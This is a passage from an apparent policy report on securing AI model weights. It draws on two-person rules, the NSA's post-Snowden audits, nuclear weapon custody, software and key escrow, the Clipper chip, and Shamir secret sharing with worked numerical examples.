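*Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, the November 1985 report of the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, made two recommendations about having a second person present around classified material in general. It suggested, as one possible control on copying, that two people be present whenever someone reproduces a classified document. It also recommended a general policy, with waivers, that nobody work alone where top-secret material is used or stored. For cryptographic material, it proposed a special access programme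 under which people with extensive access would have to agree to take a polygraph test if asked. The Defense Department had dropped an earlier programme in 1975 because of the paperwork for hundreds of thousands of employees. The commission said that many of its recommendations addressed weaknesses apparent from the espionage cases, but it did not link any recommendation to a specific case, in order to protect pending trials.

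The House committee did not include a two-person rule among its 14 key recommendations in 1987. The direct claim that Walker caused the change comes from a reader's comment on the blog of the security writer Schneier (2005). The commenter, whose service overlapped with the end of Walker's, recalled that cryptographic material required two-person control after the arrest, which "became a scheduling nightmare". By 1997, the US Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) applied TPI to all top-secret keys and the equipment that generates them. The timing is consistent with this claim, and the commission was clearly thinking along these lines, so the case probably did spread or tighten the rule. It would be too much to say that the case created the idea, since Pedersen traces two-person control to the protection of financial assets, well before nuclear weapons existed.

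The commission also found that many parts of the Defense Department neither followed nor enforced an existing rule that two witnesses sign for the destruction of every top-secret document. A witness who signs without watching makes the records look reliable but provides no protection.

### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems. After the disclosures in June 2013, the NSA drew up a list of security measures called Secure the Net. The list eventually grew to 40 measures, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms.

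In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven that dealt with privileged access, such as a system administrator's, and reported in August 2016 that the NSA had fully carried out two, partly carried out two, and failed to carry out three effectively. The auditors chose those seven because they posed a higher risk, so the result does not show how well the NSA was carrying out the other 33.

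Two-person access was one of the partial successes. The auditors visited four sites and found a consistent process for authorising people to enter the machine rooms. But at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, they found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside. The agency also had no guidance on key management, which here probably means managing the keys to the racks. Two people could enter such a room together, as the rule required, and one could then open a rack while the other was busy elsewhere in the room.

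The agency also did not know how many users had privileged access before the disclosures, and the spreadsheet it had used to count them no longer existed. It removed some users' access and made them reapply, but the total then grew again. The number of data transfer agents, the people who may move files on removable media, also rose over the following year, although one of the 40 measures was to reduce it. The audit attributed the failures mainly to the lack of a plan for carrying out the measures and judging when they were complete. The NSA's chief information officer said the agency had reacted to an urgent risk, and the agency described the progress as "a good news story" in its formal response.

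FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) made the heavily redacted audit more widely known the next year. In July 2018, Sophos, a security company, reported that another audit still found two-person access controls lacking at NSA data centres and equipment rooms. Five years had passed since Snowden's leaks, and the agency had a large budget and strong reasons to fix the problem. An AI developer or cloud host that says it has two-person access should expect an outside auditor to test that claim in person, including by checking whether the server racks are locked.

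Two-person access to a machine room would also do little against someone who copies files from a desk elsewhere. The three measures that the NSA failed to carry out effectively were aimed more directly at that risk: technical monitoring of privileged users, fewer of those users, and fewer people with authority to move files on removable media. For weights, the last group may matter most. A developer could start by counting the employees who can attach a drive to a machine that holds a readable copy.

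### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The Energy Department and its contractors build and dismantle American nuclear weapons, and the armed forces deploy them. The Defense Department's definition of its two-person rule for nuclear weapons is almost the same as the Navy's definition of two-person integrity (TPI). Both require each person to be able to detect a wrong procedure. A no-lone zone is an area that nobody may occupy without a second authorised person in sight. Pedersen reproduces a no-lone zone sign from a missile silo.

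The US Department of Energy's current rules are more detailed. Its order *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (August 2026) aims to ensure that no one has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive alone. A two-person team must be in the area unless the weapon is protected by a dual-lock system or another system that safety reviewers have evaluated. Each member must have permission to be there, understand the technical side of the task, and know the safety and security rules. Each must also be in a position to notice a wrong act and respond to it.

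The order is stricter when a mistake or sabotage would be most dangerous, for example when conventional high explosive is exposed. At those times, nobody may be alone within about six feet of the assembly. During work, both people must stay within that distance and watch everything. Someone reads each step of the written procedure aloud, the team carries it out, and someone records that it is complete. One of the pair may read only if both can step back from the assembly first. Otherwise, a third person must read. When no one is working on the assembly, the team can move away as long as it can see anyone who approaches.

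Data-centre technicians could use the same method to replace a drive or load a wrapping key. It works because the steps are known in advance. If a weapon is in a condition that no approved procedure covers, the plant must make it safe and stop. Engineers who debug a server, however, rarely know the next step until they see the result of the last one. A colleague may not be able to follow ten commands typed quickly, let alone spot the one that copies a file. It would be better to do such work on a server without real weights and to keep two-person sessions for a short list of scripted tasks.

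The Energy Department also bans unapproved movable items from areas where people work on nuclear explosives. The ban is meant for safety, but a similar ban on phones, laptops and spare drives in a machine room would serve the same purpose as the Navy's rule on empty fill devices.

Both members of the nuclear team need certification under the Human Reliability Program, which screens for reliability and physical and mental fitness. The armed forces have a similar scheme, the Personnel Reliability Program. As the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices described it in 1985, a commander reviews a person's records, certifies that they are fit for the duty, and then evaluates them periodically. The commission wanted a looser version for other sensitive jobs, because only people with access to nuclear weapons were then formally monitored for trustworthiness and stability.

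Repeating the checks made sense because the House committee found that several recent spies had met the security standards when they were hired and decided to spy only later, mostly for money. Repeated checks also strengthen a two-person rule, since the rule depends on at least one of the pair objecting. The Energy Department applies its requirements to private contractors through their contracts, so a government could do the same with the staff of an AI developer or cloud host. Many engineers might refuse jobs that involved regular medical and psychological evaluation, so the developer would want to keep the group with access to readable weights small.

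### Codes held apart from the weapon

Many American nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that prevents it from being armed without the right code. The crew that guards or carries the weapon does not normally have the code, and senior authorities release it only with an order to use the weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, some of which were at allied bases. Allied forces who seized a weapon there could not have used it as intended without the American code.

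A developer whose encrypted weights sit on a cloud host's disks is in a similar position. The host has the file and the developer has the wrapping key, so neither can start the model alone. The Energy Department's order, like the Navy's rules for encrypted keys, allows looser control of an item that is useless without something else. Its strictest two-person coverage can end once the weapon cannot detonate without a unique or coded signal, or without physical conditions that the designers specified.

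However, the code protects a weapon differently from how a wrapping key protects weights. A leaked code is useless to a thief who does not have the weapon, and the owner can change it. Changing a leaked wrapping key does not help against someone who has already copied the encrypted weights and data key. Also, a weapon is gone once it is used, while an unlocked model may run for weeks with readable weights in memory.

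### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement, and all of them should have carried dummy warheads, but six still had nuclear ones. The aircraft sat at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale the next morning, and sat there for hours before a ground crew noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the six warheads were missing from storage.

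The Air Force had several checks that should have caught the mistake. The crews that took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them should each have looked at the warheads. The bomber's navigator inspected only the side of the aircraft with the dummies. Each group seems to have assumed that an earlier one had checked. Many people were involved, so a rule that only required two people would have made no difference.

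This was a failure of custody, with no sign of theft or intended misuse. The nuclear rules did not protect the warheads because everyone thought they were dummies. To address this danger at its own sites, the Energy Department's current order requires permanent markings that distinguish real nuclear explosives from lookalikes. It also forbids transporting or staging the two together if they could be confused, unless operations require it and a safety study group has evaluated the arrangement.

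AI developers have many more lookalikes, because a training run saves hundreds of intermediate versions of a model and a test system may use files with the same names and sizes as the real ones. If someone copies the real weights into a folder labelled as test data, every system that relies on the label will treat them as unimportant, including the one that requires a second approval. The site should therefore check the file's hash against the register before each move. As with the missiles, the check is useful only if the person doing it examines the contents rather than the paperwork.

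When the crew at Barksdale found six warheads, the Air Force could confirm by counting that it had them all back, but a developer that recovered a missing drive of readable weights could not know whether someone had copied it.

### Which rule for which stage

Nuclear rules are mainly meant to prevent unauthorised use. The NNSA's *Implementation and Evaluation of Controls to Prevent Deliberate Unauthorized Use* (2011), a directive from the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, requires independent evaluations of whether the controls on work with nuclear explosives are adequate to prevent such use. The department is also concerned about theft and sabotage, but an inventory would show that a stolen warhead was missing. A cryptographic key can be stolen by copying it, which may leave the original in place, so the rules for keys concentrate on the moments when someone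 could make a copy.

For most of the life of a set of weights, the two-person rules for cryptographic keys are a better model than those for nuclear weapons. They fit whenever readable weights or a readable data key could leave a protected system, such as during an export, a backup, a repair or the loading of a wrapping key. They matter most for the keys, which are much smaller than the weights and so faster to copy. At one gigabyte per second, copying one terabyte to a drive takes about 17 minutes, so a colleague who looks away for a few seconds probably does little harm, but someone could photograph a 32-byte key in that time. It is therefore sensible to require people who handle a wrapping key to keep each other and the material in constant view, but this may be excessive for people who handle a disk of encrypted weights.

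The nuclear model fits the decision to run an AI system. A developer might want to prevent anyone from starting a system without authority, perhaps because its safeguards are off for testing or because its abilities are dangerous. An off-site authority could hold the decryption key, as with a weapon code, and release it for a particular purpose. This prevents unauthorised use of any copy that stays encrypted, but once the key is released, the developer again depends on rules about copying.

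A data centre needs parts of both the cryptographic and the nuclear rules. A no-lone zone around the racks protects against both the theft of a drive and the connection of an unauthorised device to a server. As under the nuclear rules, the second person needs technical knowledge of the task, since a guard may not notice that a technician has attached the wrong cable. A less intensive form of coverage, in which the team stands back and watches for anyone approaching, suits a room that people seldom enter. Two locks on each rack would provide the same protection overnight.

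All of these rules were designed for people who must be physically near what they want to steal. Most administrators of an AI service work remotely, and two people standing beside a server will see nothing unusual if a third person in another city reads its memory over the network.

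## Software escrow and key escrow

Two-person rules divide access among people who often work for the same employer. Escrow adds another organisation, an escrow agent that holds what the owner deposits and must hand it over under agreed conditions. Companies have deposited source code this way since at least the 1980s, and in the 1990s the US government tried something similar with encryption keys. A source-code deposit gives the agent a full copy, but an agent that holds only part of a key cannot use it alone. Key escrow is therefore the better model for keeping weights secret, despite its bad reputation.

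### How a software escrow agreement works

Suppose a hospital schedules its operations with software from a small company. The hospital has the program but not the source code, the text that programmers edit to change it. If the company fails, nobody can fix the program. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a large escrow agent, describes the usual remedy as an agreement between the developer, its client and an independent agent that stores the code.

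The company first has to make the deposit. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* allows 20 business days after signing. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the standard terms of another agent, NCC, allow 30 days. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* advises that a reasonably technical person should be able to run, maintain and modify the software from the deposit alone. That takes build scripts, documentation and third-party software as well as source code. The Escrow London template requires a new deposit after each release so that the hospital doesn't end up with source code for a version it no longer uses.

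The agent then tests the deposit as thoroughly as the parties have agreed. A basic integrity test usually confirms only that the files are present and readable. In a full verification, the agent builds the program from the deposit and checks that it runs.

Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) lists three standard conditions for release: breach of the licence agreement, failure to operate in the ordinary course of business, and bankruptcy. Almost all the agreements that reached Escode's legal reviewers modified these conditions. Escode's *Release conditions management* also gives the examples of failure to provide support and the shutdown of a hosted service.

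When the hospital claims that one of these conditions has occurred, the company normally has a fixed period to object. Under a clause that the contract database Law Insider found in four contracts, the company can state in writing that the condition has not occurred or that it has fixed the problem. The agent must then keep the deposit until the two sides give joint instructions, they settle the dispute under the contract, or a court issues an order. Iron Mountain's *The Case for Technology Escrow* describes the agent's role in much the same way.

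So the agent doesn't usually decide who is right. If the company has closed, there may be nobody left to object. But if it is still in business and insists its support is adequate, the hospital could wait months. A government that depends on an AI model for urgent work would need a faster procedure.

### How often deposits are incomplete

Iron Mountain was a leading escrow agent until it sold the business in 2021. Its *Enterprise Escrow Best Practices Report* found that over 76 percent of the deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete and could not be compiled without more input from the developer. The developer may have gone bankrupt by the time the customer needs that input.

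Iron Mountain also sold verification, so it had an interest in reporting a high share of incomplete deposits. In one product listing, it put that share at 80 to 90 percent, citing unnamed studies. The deposits it analysed may also have been unusual, since an executive said the company verified only about half of all its deposits. If the analysis and the executive's estimate cover the same period, and every unverified deposit was complete, about 38 percent of all deposits would still have been incomplete. The true share is therefore uncertain but probably large.

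The executive said that developers often leave out build instructions and third-party tools by accident. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* adds that the customer may not know how to use the code. A developer's own engineers rarely notice these problems because they have the missing tools on their machines and know the undocumented steps.

### What a model deposit would contain

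A deposit of weights alone would be incomplete in the same way. The customer would need at least the items below to run the model as the developer did.

| Item | Purpose | Likely result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and their hash | The model itself, and a way to check the file | No model, or doubt about which version it is |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to the numbers the model expects, and back | Gibberish |
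| Inference code | Loads the weights across many chips and runs the calculations | Months of work to reconstruct the architecture |
| Configuration | Layer sizes, number format, prompt format and default settings | Failure to load, or worse answers |
| Safety classifiers | Separate models that screen prompts and answers | A model without some of its safeguards |
| Hardware requirements | Type and number of chips, memory, network and drivers | A deposit that the customer has no machines to run |

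The developer should add a set of test prompts with expected answers so a verifier can tell whether the rebuilt system behaves like the original. Testing a frontier model would be expensive because the verifier needs many specialised chips.

Escrow companies already sell services for AI models. Escode's 2026 guide lists protecting AI model weights as a use of escrow. Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, which starts at $599 a month, stores models, prompts, agents and workflows, updates the deposit daily and offers optional rebuild tests. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* says that a complete deposit also includes training data, version histories and credentials. It presents the service as protection for businesses whose AI supplier might fail, be acquired or retire a model. A supplier that only rents access to another company's model has no weights to deposit, so its customers would get the prompts and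 software around the model but still depend on that other company.

### A second full copy

These arrangements protect the customer's continuity but weaken secrecy. Before the deposit, a thief had to get the weights from the developer or its host. Afterwards, the thief can also try the escrow agent, whose security may be much worse. The copy threshold for organisations is still one, but one more organisation can now copy the weights alone.

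Better verification increases the exposure. To test a model, the agent has to decrypt the weights and load them onto servers, which may belong to a third company. Daily updates need a standing connection between the developer's storage and the vault. If the deposit includes credentials, someone who breaks into the vault may also be able to use them to get into the developer's live systems. Continuity may justify these risks for an ordinary business application, but probably not for a frontier model.

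The agent could instead hold only part of the wrapping key. The developer encrypts the complete deposit in the usual two layers and divides the wrapping key by split knowledge into two parts, A and B. The government customer stores the encrypted deposit and part B, and the escrow agent stores part A. Apart from the developer, which already has the weights, no organisation can then copy them alone. Part A is not worth stealing on its own, so the agent may not need a large secure data centre or, if the government has trained the model further on classified documents, permission to hold classified material.

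As with any two-holder split, a release is impossible if either organisation refuses or loses its part. Each organisation can keep backups of its own part, and making a copy would still require both organisations. More general mathematical schemes can still permit a release when a holder is lost altogether.

The split arrangement still requires verification. The developer can run the rebuild test on its own premises while the agent's engineers watch. Afterwards, the two holders can enter their parts into an HSM, which unwraps the data key, decrypts the stored file and checks that the result matches the registered hash. Both tests are necessary because the deposit is unusable if the key is wrong or if a component such as the tokenizer is missing.

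The contract must also specify what "release" means. If the agent gives part A to the government, the government can decrypt the weights and keep them forever. If both holders instead enter their parts into an HSM that supplies the data key only to approved servers, the government can run the model without necessarily being able to read the weights. The second kind of release is partly reversible, because someone can shut the servers down.

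### How the Clipper system divided keys

The US government built a system of this kind for telephone encryption. It announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 and adopted the design as a voluntary standard in February 1994. A phone with the chip encrypted each call under a fresh session key and also sent a copy of that key, encrypted under a second key unique to the chip. Police who had recorded a call could therefore decrypt it if they obtained the chip's key. The session key is like the data key in the two-layer scheme for weights, and the chip's key is like the wrapping key.

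Each chip's key was 80 bits long. Denning and Smid described in *Key Escrowing Today* how a workstation generated the key and one random component, then compared them bit by bit to produce a second component. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held one component and a Treasury division the other. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), knowing one component made decryption no easier than knowing neither.

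The workstation also encrypted both components under another key, made from two numbers, one from each agency. Neither agency could read even its own component without the other's number. Both kept their disks in safes that required two people to open, so stealing a chip's key from storage would have taken four people, two at each agency. Each agency had four copies of its components, divided between a main store and a backup, in case a fire or an attacker destroyed one.

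The whole keys existed briefly in the room where staff programmed the chips. Officers from both agencies had to be there but were not allowed to operate the programming equipment. If one agency's only officer needed to leave the room, everyone left and the officers locked it behind them. At the end, they erased the keys from the workstation and locked its hard disks away. A developer that splits a wrapping key needs similar care when splitting it, because anyone who copies the whole key then can use it without either holder.

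### Joint release

To get a chip's key, federal investigators had to send a certification to both escrow agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) required it to name the investigating agency and the person certifying, and to state that the investigators had legal authority for the wiretap. It also had to give the docket number or similar reference, the date the authority expired, the chip's number and the decryption device's serial number.

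Two officers from each agency then carried their disks to the site in tamper-evident packages, as Denning and Smid described. They checked the device's serial number, loaded the components and typed in the expiry date. The device combined the components internally, so the police got the calls without seeing the key. When the wiretap ended, an officer ordered the device to erase the key, and both agencies received a confirmation. If none came, they were to alert the Justice Department. This was the interim procedure in mid-1994, when the agencies had not yet released any operational keys. The planned replacement was meant to erase keys automatically and provide decryption within two hours of a valid request.

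Releasing the key only to a named device, and only until a set date, is a good model for weights. A request could name the approved servers, the model version and the last day of use. However, erasing the key does not protect unencrypted weights that someone has already copied.

A less obvious weakness of the procedure was that both agencies acted on the same certification and had to release their components when they received it. A government attorney had to confirm a federal investigator's certification, but only "as soon thereafter as practicable", so an investigator who lied on the form might have obtained both components before anyone found out. Splitting the key protected well against a thief inside one agency but much less well against a dishonest request. For weights, each holder should check the request by a different route. For example, the escrow agent could confirm a court order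 with the court while the government confirms its own official's signature.

Both escrow agencies were also part of the executive branch, as were the federal investigators. NIST told the Senate in June 1994 that a working group was considering alternative escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. If investigators broke the release rules, the person they had wiretapped could not use the violation to have the evidence excluded from court.

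### What Matt Blaze found in 1994

Matt Blaze was a researcher at Bell Laboratories, part of AT&T, which made the only full Clipper product. The NSA lent him a computer card with a related chip. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalled that he set out to learn how the chip stopped people from using its encryption without sending the police a usable copy of the session key.

The chip sent the information for the police in a 128-bit field, which contained the chip's number (32 bits), the encrypted session key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), all encrypted together. The receiving chip would not decrypt a message until it had a field with a valid checksum. It could test only the checksum, because it did not have the sending chip's number or key. A random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing this test. Blaze showed that a user could try random fields on their own chip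 until one passed, then send it with the message. The receiving chip would accept the message, but the two agencies could not use the field to decrypt it.

Denning and Smid estimated that the search took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for a phone call but feasible for e-mail. They expected later cards to lock after too many failures. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not help anyone read another person's messages. It said that government researchers had known users could defeat the police feature with enough effort, and that anyone who wanted to would probably choose an easier way, such as a different encryption product.

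As NIST said, the flaw did not harm secrecy, but it meant that the escrow agents could follow every rule and still hold keys that opened nothing. A model developer could cause the same problem by re-encrypting the deposit under a new key and forgetting to send the new key parts, or by deliberately depositing the wrong ones. Right and wrong parts both look like random bits, so the holders can check their parts only by testing them together on the encrypted file.

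### Which objections apply to any key escrow

Some of the opposition to Clipper concerned avoidable design choices. The Federal Register (1994) recorded that nearly all comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard, partly because the encryption algorithm was secret and the rules restricted software versions. The weak checksum was also a fault specific to Clipper's design. An escrow arrangement for weights could avoid these faults by using published algorithms, ordinary HSMs and regular tests. However, Blaze thought Clipper would probably have failed even with a sound mechanism, because the key database was such an attractive target and the special chips made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free.

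In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson, Blaze and colleagues (1997) looked for problems that no design could avoid. They concluded that giving governments quick, secret access to encrypted data makes any system less secure and more expensive. Such access creates another route to the data, outside the owner's control, and collects keys in places worth attacking, where insiders may abuse their access. Splitting the keys between escrow agents reduces some of these risks, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and the system that reassembles the keys becomes a new target. The agents must also remain able to decrypt the data for years, during which they might relax their security, go bankrupt or sell themselves to a competitor.

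Many of the difficulties with key escrow came from scale, speed and secrecy. The United States had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request keys, and regulations required an answer within two hours. The owners of the keys, who had the most reason to notice misuse, were not supposed to know about the requests.

These three difficulties mostly disappear when one developer, one customer and one escrow agent sign a contract for one model. The parties can take days to consider a request, and the agent can tell the developer about it immediately. This is closer to ordinary escrow, in which the parties can see all the terms and the law binds the agent, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) pointed out. Abelson and colleagues accepted that owners may want a way to recover keys for stored data they cannot reproduce, and listed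 sharing knowledge of the key among several people as one option. Weights fit that description fairly well, since even a developer that could afford to repeat the training would probably not get exactly the same model. But most of the 1997 objections would apply again if a law gave the government secret access to every developer's weights.

Even under a voluntary contract, key escrow adds a route to the weights, so a developer whose only concern is secrecy should not use it. The agent's escrow business may also be sold, as Iron Mountain's was to NCC Group in June 2021. The contract should let the developer replace the agent after a sale by changing the wrapping key and splitting the new one between the government and the new agent. The former agent's part of the old key would then be useless, provided the government had destroyed every copy of the data key wrapped with the old key.

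### Release conditions for a government customer

A release that only lets the government run the model on approved servers can happen quickly and be disputed afterwards, because the parties can still end that access. A release of readable weights should wait until any dispute is resolved. This distinction also limits the damage from a false trigger. If an outage alone could release readable weights, a foreign intelligence service with access to the government's network would have a reason to cause one.

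Neither the government nor the developer should judge its own claims. The agent should decide only questions that it can settle from a document or a log. The table gives terms the two sides might agree on, with illustrative time limits.

| Condition | Who judges whether it has occurred | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer enters liquidation and no buyer takes over the contract within 60 days | The bankruptcy court; the agent confirms the order with the court | Readable weights, if the contract allows this |
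| The service is down for 72 hours | The agent, from logs that both sides receive | Use on approved servers until the service returns |
| The developer stops supporting the model | A technical expert whom both sides named in advance | Use on approved servers for the rest of the contract |
| The developer breaks another important term | An arbitrator, after the developer has had 10 days to reply | Whatever the arbitrator orders within the contract's limits |
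| The government declares an urgent national need | A judge with the necessary clearance | Use on approved servers for 30 days, renewable by the judge |
| Both sides agree to a release | The agent, from the signatures of two officers on each side | Whatever the joint instructions specify |

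## Dividing a key by secret sharing

If an escrow agent and a government customer each hold one part of a wrapping key, losing either part makes the deposit useless. Secret sharing avoids this by dividing the key among n holders so that any k of them can recover it.

### Splitting a key in two

The four-bit example of split knowledge used exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A computer gives one holder a random string R, the same length as the key S, and gives the other S XOR R. When the holders XOR their parts, R cancels out and S remains.

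The computer needs a new random string for every key. If it used the same R to split two keys, the second holder could XOR the two parts he or she received, which would cancel R and show where the keys differ.

XOR can also split a key among three holders who must all agree, using two random strings. It's clumsier when any two of the three should be enough, because the computer has to split the key separately for each pair, and every holder stores two parts. If any six of eleven holders should be enough, there are 462 possible groups, and each holder stores 252 parts. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it. The numbers are the same, with 462 padlocks and 252 keys per scientist.

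### Shamir's scheme for any two of three

Shamir's solution gives each holder a single number, however many groups there are. For a 2-of-3 split, it relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. The secret is the height where the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets the line's height at a different point.

The scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 17, for example, 16 + 1 = 0. Suppose the secret is 11 and the computer picks a random slope of 5. The line is then q(x) = 11 + 5x, and the three shares are:

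| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 5 = 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11 + 10 = 21, minus 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 + 15 = 26, minus 17 | 9 |

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret from their values, 16 and 4. The slope of the line is 4 − 16 = −12, which is the same as 5 modulo 17. Moving one step back from holder 1's point gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. Equivalently, 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, and 28 − 17 = 11.

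Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 16 at the first point. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16; if it were 1, the slope would be 15; and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the computer was equally likely to pick any slope, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power holder 1 has. The computer must be allowed to pick a slope of 0, because otherwise holder 1 could rule out 16 as the secret.

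The wrap-around is essential because without it a share can leak information about the secret. In ordinary arithmetic, holder 2's share would be 21, the secret plus twice the slope. The slope is a whole number, so twice the slope is even, and an odd share would reveal that the secret was odd.

To require k holders, the computer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients, such as a parabola when k is 3. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders. For a 32-byte key, software usually splits each byte separately, in a number system with 256 values, so each share is 32 bytes plus the holder's number.

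### Sharing the weights or sharing the key

A developer could apply secret sharing to the weights themselves, but each share would be as large as the model. The table compares this with encrypting the weights and splitting the key, for a one-terabyte model and a 2-of-3 scheme.

| | Share the weights | Encrypt the weights, share the key |
|---|---|---|
| Total storage | 3 TB of shares | 1 TB of encrypted weights and 96 bytes of shares |
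| Storage per holder | 1 TB | 32 bytes |
| Data that two holders send to start the model | 2 TB | 64 bytes |

Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. That size also makes each share harder to steal than a 32-byte key share. Splitting the weights themselves doesn't rely on a cipher, so a thief who took one share could learn nothing from it, whereas a thief who takes the encrypted weights can keep them and wait for a chance to get the key.

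Even so, sharing the key is better for nearly all purposes. The server holds readable weights in memory under either method, so a modern cipher with a 256-bit key is unlikely to be the system's weakest point. The developer can also keep several copies of the encrypted file at little extra risk, so that losing one copy doesn't make the shares useless. If the developer shares the wrapping key, one set of shares covers every encrypted copy, but anyone who rebuilds that key can unlock them all.

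### When the shares come together

Shamir suggested using the scheme for a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert magnetic cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir argued that the machine does not need protection against inspection because it contains no secrets. It contains none between signatures, but someone who tampers with it can get the whole key the next time three executives use it. A server that rebuilds a wrapping key has the same weakness.

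Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. It uses encryption based on powers, which the same small numbers can illustrate. Let g be a number for which g^17 = 1 in the system's arithmetic, so that exponents wrap around at 17 just as the shares do. The secret key is still 11. The developer publishes g^11, which lets anyone encrypt without knowing the secret.

1. To encrypt a data key, a computer picks a random number r and stores c = g^r beside the encrypted weights. It multiplies the data key by (g^11)^r, which equals c^11, and stores the result.
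2. To decrypt it, holder 1 calculates c^16 and holder 2 calculates c^4, each on their own machine.
3. The server squares holder 1's answer and divides it by holder 2's. This gives c^(2 × 16 − 4) = c^28, which equals c^11 because c^17 = 1.
4. The server divides the stored result by c^11 and has the data key.

Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out a share from the holder's answer with today's computers. Each data key has its own c, so the server needs new answers from the holders to open another one. But the server still ends up with a readable data key, and then with readable weights. Threshold decryption therefore limits a compromised server to the copies that the holders agreed to unlock, but it doesn't protect those copies. Cryptographers can also run calculations on data that stays divided, though this is much harder for a whole frontier model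 than for a key.

A simpler option is to keep the whole wrapping key in an HSM that acts only when k of n people present their credentials. This works with ordinary ciphers, and the key never reaches a server. But the quorum is only a rule the HSM enforces, like dual authorization, so someone who finds a flaw in the HSM may get the key without any holder's help. In a Shamir scheme, a thief who breaks into one holder's safe gets only one share, which is useless by itself. An owner can use both methods, with a quorum for daily operation and divided shares for the backup.

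### Wrong shares and old shares

If holder 2 submits 5 instead of 4, the calculation gives 2 × 16 − 5 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. Decryption fails, and nobody can tell from the result which share was wrong. If holder 2 did this deliberately and sees the result, they can add 1 to get the real key, while holder 1 has only the wrong key.

Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check a share without revealing it. In the example, the computer that creates the shares also publishes g^11 and g^5, which represent the secret and the slope. Holder 1 checks that g^16 equals g^11 × g^5, and holder 2 checks that g^4 equals g^11 × (g^5)^2, or g^21. Both equalities hold in this arithmetic. When a holder submits a share, the others can test it in the same way and identify a false one. An escrow agent could use these checks to catch an owner who deposits the wrong key parts, which the agent cannot detect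 when the owner splits the key by XOR. The agent would also have to confirm that the owner encrypted the weights under the matching public key.

A thief could steal one share this year and another the next. Shamir noted that the holders can change all the shares while keeping the secret the same, by switching to a new line that crosses the vertical axis at the same height. For example, a slope of 2 instead of 5 gives new shares of 13, 15 and 0. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would calculate 2 × 16 − 15 = 17, or 0, which is not the secret.

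The holders can replace their shares without rebuilding the key. In this example, each can add 14 times his or her own number to the old share, so holder 1's share changes from 16 to 30, which is 13 modulo 17. The 14 should be the sum of random numbers that all the holders contribute, because a thief who knew it could convert an old share into a new one. Every holder must also destroy the old share. If two old shares survive in forgotten backups, a thief can still use them to recover the key.

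Re-sharing helps only while a thief has fewer than k shares from the same set, so a developer might sensibly re-share every few months and whenever a holder leaves. Once someone has rebuilt the wrapping key, new shares of that key don't help, and the owner has to replace it. Neither re-sharing nor replacing the key undoes a theft if someone already has a usable copy of the weights.

### Choosing k and n

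In Shamir's scheme, as under any k-of-n rule, it takes k holders to copy the key and n − k + 1 to block its recovery. Shamir recommended choosing n = 2k − 1, which makes these two numbers equal. In a 3-of-5 split, for example, a fire could destroy two shares and a thief could copy two of the other three. The owner could still recover the key from the three remaining shares, but the thief's two copies would not be enough.

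The choice also depends on how likely each kind of failure is. Suppose that, over some period, each holder has a 2 percent chance of being compromised and each share a 5 percent chance of being lost, with all these events independent. A thief succeeds if at least k holders are compromised, and the key becomes unrecoverable if at least n − k + 1 shares are lost. For 2-of-3, the chance of theft is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent.

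| Split | Copy threshold | Stop threshold | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.12% |

A 2-of-2 split makes theft 50 times less likely than with a single holder but nearly doubles the chance of losing the key. Adding a third holder, while still requiring only two shares to rebuild the key, triples the chance of theft, which is still small, and makes loss about 13 times less likely. A 3-of-5 split makes both theft and loss less likely than either of these splits, but it requires five people or organisations that the owner trusts. All these figures are too optimistic if the holders are not independent, for example because one supplier runs all their computers.

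### The internet's root key

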